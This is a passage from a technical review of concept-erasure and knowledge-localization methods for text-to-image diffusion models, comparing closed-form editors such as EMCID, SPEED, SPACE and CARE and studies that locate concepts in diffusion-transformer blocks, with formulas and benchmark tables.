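In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each cross-attention matrix multiplies token vectors of 768 numbers. Fixing the outputs for 768 linearly independent vectors determines the whole matrix, so it can satisfy at most 768 independent exact requirements. Each concept to erase or keep exactly as it was uses up one of them. An editor who freezes 700 independent names has 68 dimensions left for all the edits. Gandikota and colleagues put 1,000 artists on UCE's two lists. If 999 of those names span the whole space, as they probably do, changing the output for the last one also changes some of the others. UCE's least-squares formula spreads the damage among them.

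Interference starts long before the count reaches 768, because token vectors overlap. In the two-dimensional example used for TIME and UCE, the target was $(1,0)$ and its neighbour $(0.6,0.8)$. If the neighbour's output must stay exactly the same, the matrix can change only along $(0.8,-0.6)$, the direction perpendicular to the neighbour. Making the full edit at the target then shifts the output at $(0,1)$ by 75% of the edit, in the opposite direction. If the neighbour's overlap with the target were 0.95 instead of 0.6, that shift would be about 300%. The side effects of exact protection are therefore small for unrelated concepts and grow as the protected concept gets closer to the target.

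### EMCID: more room in the text encoder

Xiong and colleagues designed EMCID (Editing Massive Concepts In Diffusion Models, March 2024) to fit more edits into the text encoder. ReFACT edits one MLP matrix, which takes 3,072 numbers as input, and EMCID changes eleven such matrices. It first finds an edit value for each concept separately, as ReFACT does, and then writes them all at once, as MEMIT does for language models.

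Suppose "the US president" should now give Joe Biden. The edit key $k$ is the MLP's inner activation at the last subject token, and the old output is $v=Wk$. EMCID searches for an offset $\delta$ so that $v+\delta$ makes the source prompt $p$ behave like the destination prompt $p'$. Write $e$ for the encoder's end-of-sequence vector and $c$ for all its token vectors, with a subscript $\delta$ when the offset is in place. The two losses are

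$$L_{\text{txt}}=\lVert e_\delta(p)-e(p')\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_\delta(p))-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c(p'))\rVert^2 .$$

The first loss, $L_{\text{txt}}$, compares the two prompts inside the encoder. For the second, $L_{\text{noise}}$, the model generates images of Biden, the researchers add noise to get $x_t$, and the loss compares the U-Net's predictions of that noise under the two prompts. The search minimizes $L_{\text{noise}}+0.01\,L_{\text{txt}}$ over 200 gradient steps. A user can also supply photographs instead of a destination prompt, in which case the second loss compares the U-Net's prediction with the noise added to the photographs.

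The next step puts the keys of all the concepts into a matrix $K_E$ and their new values into $V^*$, and updates each layer by

$$\hat W=W+\alpha\,(V^*-WK_E)K_E^{\top}\big[(1-\alpha)C_0+\alpha K_EK_E^{\top}\big]^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ summarizes the keys of existing associations. EMCID estimates it from image captions instead of Wikipedia text. With $\alpha=0.5$ the formula reduces to MEMIT's, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the edits. EMCID edits the layers in order from lowest to highest.

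Xiong and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trying every range of layers, not by tracing. They tested each range with 100 edits and averaged a score for the success of the edits with a score for the effect on other concepts. Wider ranges made the edits stronger but did more harm to other concepts. Layers 0 to 10, which are all the layers that can be edited this way, had the best average. They later used the same kind of test to compare EMCID with other editors, so the comparison probably favours EMCID a little.

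Adding the noise loss to the text loss improved EMCID's results only slightly. In the 100-edit test, a classifier's confidence in the intended class rose by 0.533 with both losses and by 0.513 with the text loss alone, while confidence in other classes fell by 0.140 and 0.143, respectively. Xiong and colleagues attribute UCE's weaker results to its neglect of the diffusion process, but EMCID's text loss also neglects that process and does nearly as well alone as with the noise loss. The choice of matrices and the way the edits are combined seem to explain the gap better.

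### Testing 300 classes and 1,000 artists

To test edits in bulk, the team built ICEB, a benchmark based on ImageNet. ChatGPT wrote prompts for the classes, and the team kept 3,300 prompts for 666 classes that the unedited model could draw recognizably. Up to 300 of these classes are then edited so that the model draws a different class instead. Each replacement is one of the five nearest remaining classes by CLIP text distance, so an edit might turn a timber wolf into a tiger. The scores are changes in an image classifier's average confidence in the old class, in the new class, in the new class when the prompt uses another name for the old one, and in classes that nobody edited. EMCID kept most of its effect up to 300 edits, while TIME, UCE and ReFACT became much less successful as the number of edits grew.

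A second task corrects names that the model misunderstands. "Snowbird", for example, should give the same bird as "junco", its more popular name. The team corrected 140 such names at once and gave UCE 200 ImageNet classes to preserve:

| | Right class, simple prompts | Right class, varied prompts | Unedited classes | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.75 | 12.71 | 138.42 |
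| EMCID | +0.57 | +0.35 | −0.14 | 26.24 | 15.00 |
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 26.62 | 13.93 |

The first three columns are changes in classifier confidence, and the last two are measured on ordinary MS-COCO captions. UCE broke the model, while EMCID kept it working. However, EMCID lowered confidence on unedited classes by 0.14, which is more damage than one would infer from the CLIP score and FID.

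The headline figure of 1,000 concepts comes from the different and easier task of making the model treat artists' names as "art". The team edited only layers 7 to 10 for this task. Scores on ordinary captions hardly changed even after 1,000 artists were erased, whereas UCE had broken the model by the time it erased 500. The evidence that the 1,000 styles disappeared consists of sample images. The model could still generate *The Starry Night* after Van Gogh's name was erased, so the team had to erase the title separately.

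EMCID also has drawbacks. It did slightly worse than ReFACT on single edits in TIMED and about as well on those in RoAD. Finding each edit value takes up to 92 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so finding 1,000 could take a day, although the searches can run in parallel on several cards. EMCID also couldn't remove nudity, which UCE can partly do.

### Editing only in the free directions

Other researchers still edited cross-attention but changed how an editor protects concepts. UCE minimizes a sum of errors that includes errors on the protected concepts, so its solution can damage them slightly if that improves the edit. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the edit to directions that don't affect the protected vectors at all.

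Put the protected vectors side by side as the columns of $C_P$. The method first decomposes

$$C_PC_P^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

and collects the columns of $U$ whose entries in $\Lambda$ are zero in a matrix $\hat U$. These columns span the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to every protected vector. The matrix $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects any vector onto that space. Since $PC_P=0$, a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the outputs for all protected vectors exactly as they were, whatever $\Delta$ is.

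SPEED then looks for the change of this form that sends the vectors to erase, $C_E$, to the old outputs of their replacements, $C_*$:

$$\min_\Delta\ \lVert (W+\Delta P)C_E-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta P=W(C_*-C_E)C_E^{\top}P\,M,\qquad M=(C_EC_E^{\top}P+I)^{-1}.$$

Two vectors get additional protection because every generation uses them: the marker at the start of each prompt, and the empty prompt that guidance relies on. With these as the columns of $C_2$, a Lagrange multiplier adds one more factor,

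$$\Delta P=W(C_*-C_E)C_E^{\top}P\,Q\,M,\qquad Q=I-MC_2(C_2^{\top}PMC_2)^{-1}C_2^{\top}P,$$

and multiplying the result by $C_2$ confirms that these outputs don't change either.

The double projections of Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) give almost the same result. The first projection replaces the vector $c$ to be erased with the nearest vector $c_*$ in the span of some "safe" concepts. The second keeps the edit inside the null space. If the columns of $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span that space, every permitted change has the form $ZU_2^{\top}$. With $x=U_2^{\top}c$ and $b=W(c_*-c)$, the edit must satisfy $Zx=b$, and the smallest solution is $Z=bx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$.

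For a single concept, and without SPEED's two extra constraints, the two methods can be written side by side:

$$\Delta W_{\text{SPEED}}=\frac{W(c_*-c)(Pc)^{\top}}{1+\lVert Pc\rVert^2},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{double}}=\frac{W(c_*-c)(Pc)^{\top}}{\lVert Pc\rVert^2}.$$

They differ only by the 1 in the denominator. Both depend on $Pc$, the part of the erased concept that the protected concepts don't share. If that part is small, SPEED makes only a fraction of the edit, while double projections make all of it but need a large change to the weights. In the two-dimensional example, $\lVert Pc\rVert^2$ is 0.64, so SPEED makes 39% of the edit. Real token vectors are probably long enough for the 1 to matter much less, as TIME's insensitivity to small values of $\lambda$ suggests.

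Li and colleagues also claim to prove that UCE always disturbs its protected concepts, but a protected vector perpendicular to all the others on both lists doesn't move at all. Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which the disturbance depends on overlap, is safer.

### Protecting fewer concepts to protect them better

The null space has $768-\text{rank}(C_P)$ dimensions, so a long and varied list of protected concepts leaves few or no directions for the edit. The usual remedy is to also allow edits along directions in which the protected vectors have only small components, which makes the protection approximate.

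SPEED instead shortens the list of protected concepts. It computes the edit without any protection, measures how far each concept's output would move, and keeps only the concepts that would move more than average. It then adds variations of those concepts, made with noise in the directions that change $W$'s output least. Li and colleagues tested each part by erasing Van Gogh and using FID to measure how much images in four other painters' styles changed after the edit. The average FID was 50.4 with the basic null-space method and 48.2 after they also protected the start marker and the empty prompt. Shortening the list gave the largest single improvement, lowering the average to 38.0, and adding the variations lowered it to 29.4.

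Their main test erases celebrities. A face-recognition model names the person in each image, for the erased celebrities and for 100 others:

| Erased | Method | Erased people still recognized (%) | Other people recognized (%) | CLIP score on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | UCE | 0.2 | 71.2 | 24.07 |
| 10 | SPEED | 1.8 | 89.1 | 26.47 |
| 50 | UCE | 0.0 | 31.9 | 13.45 |
| 50 | SPEED | 3.5 | 88.5 | 26.46 |
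| 100 | UCE | 0.0 | 20.9 | 13.49 |
| 100 | SPEED | 5.9 | 85.5 | 26.22 |

The unedited model scored 89.7% on the other people and had a CLIP score of 26.53. SPEED erased 100 celebrities in 5 seconds. MACE, the best of the fine-tuning methods in the comparison, took 29 minutes and preserved the other people slightly less well (80.2%). UCE collapsed at 50 celebrities, earlier than in its own test with artists.

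SPEED's advantage over UCE is smaller when the target is a single artist. Li and colleagues write that SPEED changes every non-target concept less than the other methods do, but their results include two exceptions. UCE changed Monet less than SPEED did when the target was Picasso, and changed Picasso less when the target was Monet.

### Ten objects, one at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested double projections on the ten Imagenette classes, erasing one class per model, so their results say little about edits in bulk. For each class they chose a fixed replacement, such as a box for a cassette player and a cucumber for a tench, which means this test uses only the second projection. A classifier then looked for the erased object and for the other nine. The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent, were:

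| | Erased object still recognized | Drop in accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| UCE, all ten classes | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Double projections, all ten classes | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| UCE, without cassette player and golf ball | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Double projections, without these two | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The last two rows, calculated from the results for each class, matter because UCE's code edits only the last token of a phrase. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" gives the model something like "golf sphere", from which it still draws golf balls. Without these two classes, UCE erases almost as well as double projections, but the difference in preservation remains.

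Accuracy on protected concepts can drop even when the outputs for the protected vectors don't change at all, because the constraint covers one vector per concept and a word like "church" has a slightly different vector in every prompt. The guarantee is exact only for the listed vector and approximate for the others. SPEED has the same limitation and tries to cover more of these vectors with its added variations. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem on FLUX by editing the encoder's embedding layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context.

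### Setting most of the matrix to zero

Stable Diffusion XL poses a different difficulty. Its cross-attention key and value matrices hold 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in version 1.5, and *Empty SPACE* (May 2026) reports that closed-form edits often have little effect there. Its method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's loss $L$:

$$\min_W\ L(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}| .$$

This penalty pushes entries of the matrix to exactly zero, but the equation no longer has a one-step solution. SPACE therefore repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It moves the matrix a short way down the gradient of $L$, then shrinks every entry toward zero by a fixed amount. With a shrinkage of 0.1, for example, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and an entry of 0.08 becomes 0. Between 80% and 90% of the entries become zero. The gradient has a simple formula, so the procedure needs no backpropagation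 through the image generator and finishes in under two minutes.

These are the CLIP scores between images and artists' names after removing Van Gogh:

| | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.81 | 33.67 | 34.06 | 32.49 | 35.53 |
| UCE | 33.56 | 33.60 | 33.68 | 32.45 | 35.52 |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 31.88 | 27.85 | 31.70 | 30.99 |

UCE had almost no effect. SPACE lowered Van Gogh's score by 3.8 points, but it lowered Picasso's by 6.2 and Warhol's by 4.5. *Empty SPACE* calls this the best trade-off among the methods it compares, which is hard to accept when two artists the edit should have preserved lost more than the one it was meant to remove. A likely reason, judging from the formula, is that the penalty applies to the matrix itself rather than to the *change* in the matrix, so it removes weights unrelated to Van Gogh. The damage also depended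 on the edit, since Picasso's score fell by only 3.2 points when SPACE removed Van Gogh and Monet together.

### Subtracting a concept during generation

All the methods so far give a matrix that treats every prompt by the same linear rule, which is where the limit of 768 comes from. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, published in July, leave the weights alone and change the attention values while the model generates an image. Let $t$ be the attention value that a concept such as Snoopy normally produces. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts from each attention value $v$ its component along $t$. Theirs, called CARE, subtracts the component along a different direction $d$:

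$$v'=v-g\,\frac{d^{\top}v}{d^{\top}d}\,d,\qquad d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

The rows of $B$ are the attention values of $M$ concepts to keep. The inverse reduces the parts of $t$ that those concepts share, such as the general look of a cartoon. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the direction of $t$'s component outside the span of the kept concepts, which is the counterpart of $Pc$ in the null-space methods. When $\gamma$ is very large, the method reduces to AdaVD. The factor $g$ is a gate that no fixed matrix can reproduce. It stays near zero unless $v$ resembles $t$, so most prompts are almost unchanged.

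With Snoopy as the target, CARE lowered his CLIP score to 19.4, compared with 20.3 for AdaVD, and changed images of all five other subjects less. Mickey Mouse's FID, for example, was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD. With Snoopy and Mickey both as targets, CARE again changed the other subjects less but erased Mickey less well, with a CLIP score of 22.6 compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. Upman and colleagues took the figures for AdaVD and the other methods from earlier work without rerunning them, and UCE isn't among those methods. CARE also protects a model only when its owner runs it, because anyone who has the files can leave out the extra step. Li and colleagues therefore call such methods fragile for openly released models.

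### What CLIP scores and classifiers miss

A model can get a perfect erasure score because it is broken. UCE scores 0% for 50 and 100 celebrities, but its CLIP score of 13, in the last column of the table, shows that its images no longer match their captions. Combining erasure and preservation into one number doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the share of erased people who go unrecognized and the share of others who are still recognized. On this measure, UCE scores 34.6 after erasing 100 celebrities, which is higher than the unedited model's 17.7.

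A lower CLIP score isn't always better, even when the model works. Li and colleagues argue that after Snoopy has disappeared from the images, a further drop in his score usually means the edit has begun to damage other things, which they call over-erasure. Ranking methods by the lowest score therefore rewards over-erasure, and the score alone doesn't show at what point Snoopy disappeared.

Classifiers can overstate erasure when two labels describe nearly the same object. ImageNet has separate labels for cassette players and tape players, so a model that still draws the same machine can appear to have forgotten it if the classifier picks the other label. Zhang and colleagues merge such labels before counting, which makes erasure harder to achieve and makes their percentages hard to compare with those of earlier papers. A classifier also checks only whether the object is recognizable, not whether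 the image still matches the rest of the prompt, for instance whether "Snoopy on a beach" still gives a beach.

MS-COCO captions were too general a test of preservation, as they had been for TIME. They revealed almost none of the damage that EMCID did to other ImageNet classes.

### Suppressed or removed

Tests in *Empty SPACE* confirm that erased concepts can often be recovered from an edited model. A low score after an edit is therefore evidence that the model no longer generates the concept for the tested prompts, but much weaker evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of it.

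The design of these methods also suggests that "erasure" in these papers is best understood as suppression. EMCID, like Diff-QuickFix, leaves the U-Net unedited. UCE, SPEED and double projections, as used on Stable Diffusion, change only how the U-Net processes the prompt. None of them includes a step to locate the weights that produce an artist's brushstrokes or a person's face. These scores do not show that an artist's style is gone from the model.

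## Localizing knowledge in diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, so they lack the down-blocks and up-blocks that earlier studies searched. Some also have no separate cross-attention layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched three of these models, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX, and found that the important blocks differ between models and between kinds of concept. Fine-tuning only a few of those blocks removed an artist's style about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

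The newer method ranks the blocks by an attention measure and tests only the top-ranked ones by intervention, so it may never test a block with a low attention score. LocoGen instead uses the intervention itself to select layers, by swapping prompts.

### How the text gets in

Peebles and Xie (2023), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the latent into small patches and treated each patch as a token, like a word in a language model. A stack of similar blocks then processed all the tokens. Their model generated images from a class label instead of a prompt, and they tried several ways of feeding in the label, including cross-attention and adding the label to the sequence of image tokens. Text-to-image models have since adopted versions of both methods.

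PixArt-α and SANA both use cross-attention, and every block receives the same token vectors from the text encoder, as in Stable Diffusion 1. *Lay2Story* (2025) describes each PixArt-α block as having a self-attention layer for the image, a cross-attention layer for the text, and linear layers that compute scales and shifts for normalization. SANA uses a small language model as its text encoder.

FLUX follows the design that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. Text and image tokens go through one shared attention operation, and both change:

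$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}},Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}},K_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_{\text{txt}},V_{\text{img}}].$$

The square brackets join the text and image tokens into one sequence. An image patch can therefore attend to "Gogh" or to another patch, and "Gogh" can attend to the patches. The vector for "Gogh" changes from block to block and from one denoising step to the next, which complicates the use of closed-form editors that rely on a fixed vector for each word.

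FLUX.1 has 57 blocks. The first 19, called "double-stream" blocks, use separate weight matrices for text and image, and the other 38 use shared ones. The text stream holds vectors from T5. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a second route for the prompt through a single CLIP vector, which summarizes the prompt and helps set the scales and shifts inside the blocks. If an intervention changes only the text tokens, the original prompt can still affect the image through the CLIP vector.

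| Model | Blocks | How the text reaches the image |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 28 | Cross-attention |
| SANA | 10 | Cross-attention |
| FLUX.1 | 57 | Shared attention, plus a summary vector |

### The LocK dataset

Zarei and colleagues built a dataset called LocK (Localization of Knowledge) with six categories. Each prompt that names a concept has a neutral version that uses a general phrase instead, so "The Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert".

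| Category | Concepts | Example | Neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | Claude Monet | a painting |
| Sensitive content | 50 | A dead body covered in blood | a person |
| Animals | 40 | A black panther | an animal |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | Batman | a character |
| Celebrities | 30 | Albert Einstein | a person |
| Places | 20 | The Eiffel Tower | a place |

The artists come from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and GPT-4o helped to write the rest. Each concept has 10 to 20 prompts for locating the blocks and another 20 to 30 for testing them. Of the 62,400 prompts in the full set, 89% are about artistic style, so the comparison between categories relies on a few dozen concepts in each of the other five.

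### Scoring a block by attention

For each block, the method measures how much the concept's tokens add to the image tokens. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{attn}^h_{i,j}\,v^h_jW^h_o\Big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h$ indexes the $H$ attention heads, $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the image token's attention weight on the text token in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's attention value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that maps the head's output back to the size of an image token's vector. The formula adds the text token's contributions to the image token across all heads and takes the length of the resulting vector.

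This score can rank blocks differently than attention weights alone. Suppose a model has one head, and "Gogh" gets 60% of a patch's attention in one block, where its converted value has length 1. In another block it gets only 20%, but its converted value has length 5. The contributions are 0.6 and 1.0, so the second block scores higher.

To score each block, Zarei and colleagues average the contribution over all image tokens, combine it over the tokens that name the concept, and average again over prompts and random seeds. The $K$ blocks with the highest scores are the located blocks. Unlike LocoGen's layers, these blocks don't have to be adjacent.

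The score doesn't compare the concept with anything, so a block that adds long vectors to the image regardless of the word would rank high for Van Gogh, Batman and giraffes alike. Subtracting the score of the neutral phrase would show which blocks respond to the name in particular.

### Giving the located blocks a neutral prompt

To test the ranking, the researchers use LocoGen's prompt swap, feeding the neutral prompt only to the located blocks. They judge the images with CLIP and by asking LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether the concept appears. For artists, they use CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors), a measure of style similarity.

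The swap is simple in PixArt-α because each block receives the encoder's output directly. FLUX requires two runs, one with the original prompt and one with the neutral prompt. The researchers replace the text vectors entering the located blocks in the original run with those from the neutral run.

The results for FLUX may be hard to compare with the others because each FLUX block passes its updated text on to the next. If block 5 receives "a character" instead of "Batman", then block 6 receives text computed from "a character" too, unless the code restores the original text. The paper's description doesn't mention restoring it. Without that step, a swap in one early block would keep the name from reaching most of the model, and the count of located blocks would be too low.

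### Which knowledge is concentrated

For each model, Zarei and colleagues counted how often each block ranked in the top 40% across many concepts. In SANA, the same small group of blocks kept appearing, and the researchers describe the model's knowledge as highly concentrated. In PixArt-α, the top-ranked blocks varied more across concepts, though some still dominated.

However, this method selects 40% of the blocks for every concept in every model. The count therefore measures how much the selected blocks overlap between concepts, and a model could score as concentrated even if each concept needed many blocks. The swaps are better evidence of how many blocks a concept needs, since they show how many blocks the name must be removed from before the concept disappears.

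In FLUX, as more blocks were swapped, LLaVA's recognition scores fell much more for copyrighted characters, places and celebrities than for animals. Swapping only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for the characters. The researchers conclude that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely. That may be right, but the neutral phrases also differ in how much they reveal about the target. For some prompts, the model might well draw the right animal by chance from "an animal", but it will rarely draw Albert Einstein from "a person".

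In PixArt-α, the number of blocks that had to be swapped to remove an artist's recognizable style varied by artist. Swapping four of the 28 blocks was enough for about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style typically required six to eight and Van Gogh's around 12. Since 12 blocks is 43% of the total, Van Gogh's style is hardly localized.

The team gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks they needed and asked whether the groups differed in style. According to its output, abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. For example, Monet's style took more blocks to remove than Patrick Caulfield's flat shapes. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model can produce a pattern for almost any list of painters. Fame could also affect the number of blocks, since Monet and Van Gogh probably appear in the training data far more often than Caulfield.

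These counts also depend on the threshold for treating a style as removed. According to the appendix, a style is removed once its CSD "distance" from images without the style exceeds 0.82, but that distance should shrink as the style disappears. In another experiment, the average CSD score starts at 0.85 and falls below 0.78 after a swap. It is therefore more likely that a style is treated as removed when the image's similarity to the artist's style falls below 0.82.

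Some of the 12 blocks needed for Van Gogh's style may be backups for others, so the style isn't necessarily split into 12 parts. The same caveat applies to the causal states in Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

### Does attention find the best blocks?

Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with a brute-force search on PixArt-α. The search tried every run of six adjacent blocks (28 runs, counting those that wrap around from the last block to the first) and kept the one whose swap removed style best. Lower scores mean less of the style remains:

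| | CLIP score | CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Six blocks chosen by attention | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |
| Best six adjacent blocks | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |

The attention ranking achieved 84% of the best drop in CLIP score and 86% of the best drop in CSD score, and it was about 28 times faster, so it works well as a shortcut. But the ranking could have produced any of the 376,740 possible sets of six blocks out of 28, and a search of only 28 sets still found a better one. High attention is therefore a useful sign of where a swap will work, but it doesn't identify the most influential set.

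The paper gives only the best CSD score from the brute-force search, which must have scored all 28 runs of six. The average score would help in judging the ranking. If most runs lowered the score to about 0.78, the ranking would be no better than chance.

### Training five blocks instead of 28

The researchers then used the located blocks for two practical tasks on PixArt-α. Both update the weights through gradient training, so neither is a closed-form edit.

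For unlearning, they followed Concept Ablation, one of the methods that Diff-QuickFix had been compared with. For example, the model generates an image from the prompt "a character running" and then trains on that image with the caption "the Batman running", until it treats Batman as a generic character. They removed 30 artists' styles this way, choosing the artists whom PixArt-α imitates best.

For personalization, "Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers" uses DreamBooth, which teaches a model one particular subject, such as the user's own dog, from three to five photographs. PixArt-α has no prior knowledge of that dog, so the method locates the blocks for the class "dog" and trains those.

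| | Unlearning a style | Personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks trained | 5 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Main task, compared with training every block | About equal | Better |
| Related concepts | Better preserved | Better preserved |
| Image quality (FID) | Better | Better |
| Cost | 15–20% faster, about 30% less memory | Faster, less memory |

The paper plots the quality scores as curves without stating their values, so only the savings have exact figures. The savings are modest for a method that leaves 82% of the blocks unchanged, because each image still has to pass through all 28 blocks during training, and gradients have to propagate back at least to the earliest block that changes.

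As with LocoEdit, the better preservation may come simply from changing fewer weights. Again, there is no comparison with changing lower-ranked blocks instead, which would help test this.

Van Gogh's style survived swaps in fewer than about 12 blocks, yet training only five blocks removed styles about as well as training them all. Training may make the five blocks counteract the style that the other 23 still add. If so, the number of blocks that must be swapped to remove a style is a poor guide to how many an edit has to change.

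### The layer that writes the sign

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński et al., 2025) reports a version of the missing comparison for a different ability, writing legible words inside a picture. It covers Stable Diffusion XL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, but only the last is a diffusion transformer with shared attention.

The researchers use pairs of prompts, such as one for a sign that says "summer" and one for a sign that says "spring". They run the model on the "spring" prompt and save the text's attention keys and values in every layer. Then they run it on the "summer" prompt and replace the keys and values in one layer with the saved ones. Text-recognition software checks which word appears in the image. Unlike Zarei and colleagues, they test every layer this way and choose layers based on the results.

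In Stable Diffusion 3, this avoids most of the problem with passing text from block to block, because the text stream itself still comes from "summer". (A little of "spring" can leak onward, since text tokens also attend to the overwritten values.)

They located three of 70 layers in Stable Diffusion XL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, in each case less than 1% of the model's parameters. A further experiment shows how completely these layers control the word. The scores compare letters, so even a wrong word gets some credit:

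| Model | Old word, no overwrite | New word, no overwrite | Old word, after | New word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

If the new word fully replaced the old one, its score should rise to about the old word's original level. It rose 80% of the way in Stable Diffusion XL and 75% in DeepFloyd, but only a third of the way in Stable Diffusion 3. The old word nearly vanished in all three. So the single layer in Stable Diffusion 3 seems necessary for writing the right word, but changing it often isn't enough to write a new one correctly.

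The located layers were also selective. When the researchers changed the rest of the prompt in those layers, for instance from a sign to a book cover, the picture still followed the original description and only the word in it changed.

Changing the style of lettering in Stable Diffusion 3 from handwritten to neon, graffiti or comic required overwriting at least seven of the 24 layers, which also changed the background. This is consistent with the results for PixArt-α, where some styles needed many blocks. However, the two studies used different models and selected layers differently, so the seven layers can't be compared directly with the 12 blocks needed for Van Gogh's style.

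Staniszewski and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL to render text better, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. When they applied LoRA to all 70 cross-attention layers, the model began to overfit after 20 epochs, and its images lost much of their variety. The text kept improving, with little loss in other respects, when they applied LoRA only to the three located layers. Training those three layers on 20,000 images also produced better text than training all 70 on 200,000.

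They repeated the training on other sets of three adjacent layers, some with high scores in the overwriting test and some with low ones. None performed nearly as well as the located set, and some made the model's writing worse than before. So the location mattered here, not just the small number of trained weights. This result is much better evidence for targeted training than the PixArt-α experiments provide, though it concerns an ability with an unusually clear location.

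### Layer roles in FLUX

Other researchers have studied what individual layers of FLUX do, without looking for particular concepts. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (*FreeFlux*, 2025) tested how much each layer relies on position. FLUX marks the position of each image token by rotating the token's query and key. The team removed or shifted the positions of the keys in one layer at a time and compared the new image with the original, for 50 prompts with five seeds each. They took a large change as a sign that the layer relied on position, and a small change as a sign that it matched tokens by content.

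Layer 2 was the most sensitive to position and layer 0 the least, but sensitivity showed no simple trend with depth. Wei and colleagues list layers 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54 and 55 as position-dependent. Their inference about content is weaker, because a layer that barely affects the image would pass the same test.

They also tested whether these roles help with editing an image during generation. To make a standing dog jump without changing its looks, they copied the image keys and values from the original image into some of the layers. Copying into the content layers scored 0.153 on how well the change in the image matched the change in the prompt. Copying into the position layers scored 0.057 and into all layers 0.008, because both mostly reproduced the original image. For adding an object, the position and content layers scored almost the same (0.202 and 0.198), but the position layers preserved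 the rest of the image better.

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the influence of the text does follow a trend with depth. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image, they changed one block at a time by removing it, setting its text vectors to zero, or doubling them. Zeroing the text did the most harm in roughly the first 20 blocks, while later blocks mainly affected fine detail. Removing a middle block often changed little, so some of the middle layers on Wei and colleagues' content list may not matter much. Removing one of the first few blocks did a lot of damage, so layer 0 matters even though it ignores position.

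The method itself could cause part of the trend. If the zeros pass from one block to the next, zeroing an early block removes the prompt from most of the model, while zeroing a late one removes it only from the last few blocks. Zeros are also an input the model was not trained on, much like the noise in causal tracing.

Colour, shape and spatial relations all followed similar curves in this study, whereas Zarei and colleagues found clear differences between characters and animals. Both results can be true, since a model may process ordinary adjectives alike and still process "Batman" differently from "giraffe". The roles also vary between models. *TexTailor* reports that missing text in the middle layers affected Qwen-Image less than FLUX, and *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) found that the links between blocks and attributes such as texture and colour in FLUX.1 didn't match those in Stable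 Diffusion 3.5.

For text-to-video models, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, choose which layers to train by how well each one separates the target concept from everything else. This avoids relying on attention, which newer encoders make harder to interpret. FLUX.2, for example, wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template before a vision-language model encodes it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that 92% of the image tokens' attention to this text went to the template and only 8% to the words of the prompt. Attention weight isn't the same as contribution, but a score that counts only the tokens of "Van Gogh" would miss any information about him in the template tokens.

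## Closed-form edits on FLUX and autoregressive image generators

TIME's equation requires a matrix that receives the same input vector for a word throughout generation, as the cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion do. FLUX has no separate cross-attention, and its text tokens change from block to block. An editing method can solve the equation for the text encoder's output vector, but a later block, such as block 30, may never receive that vector.

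FLUX receives the prompt as both T5 token vectors and a CLIP summary vector, so an edit that removes "Van Gogh" from one encoder leaves the name in the other. In the 38 blocks where text and image share weight matrices, an edit also affects patches unrelated to Van Gogh.

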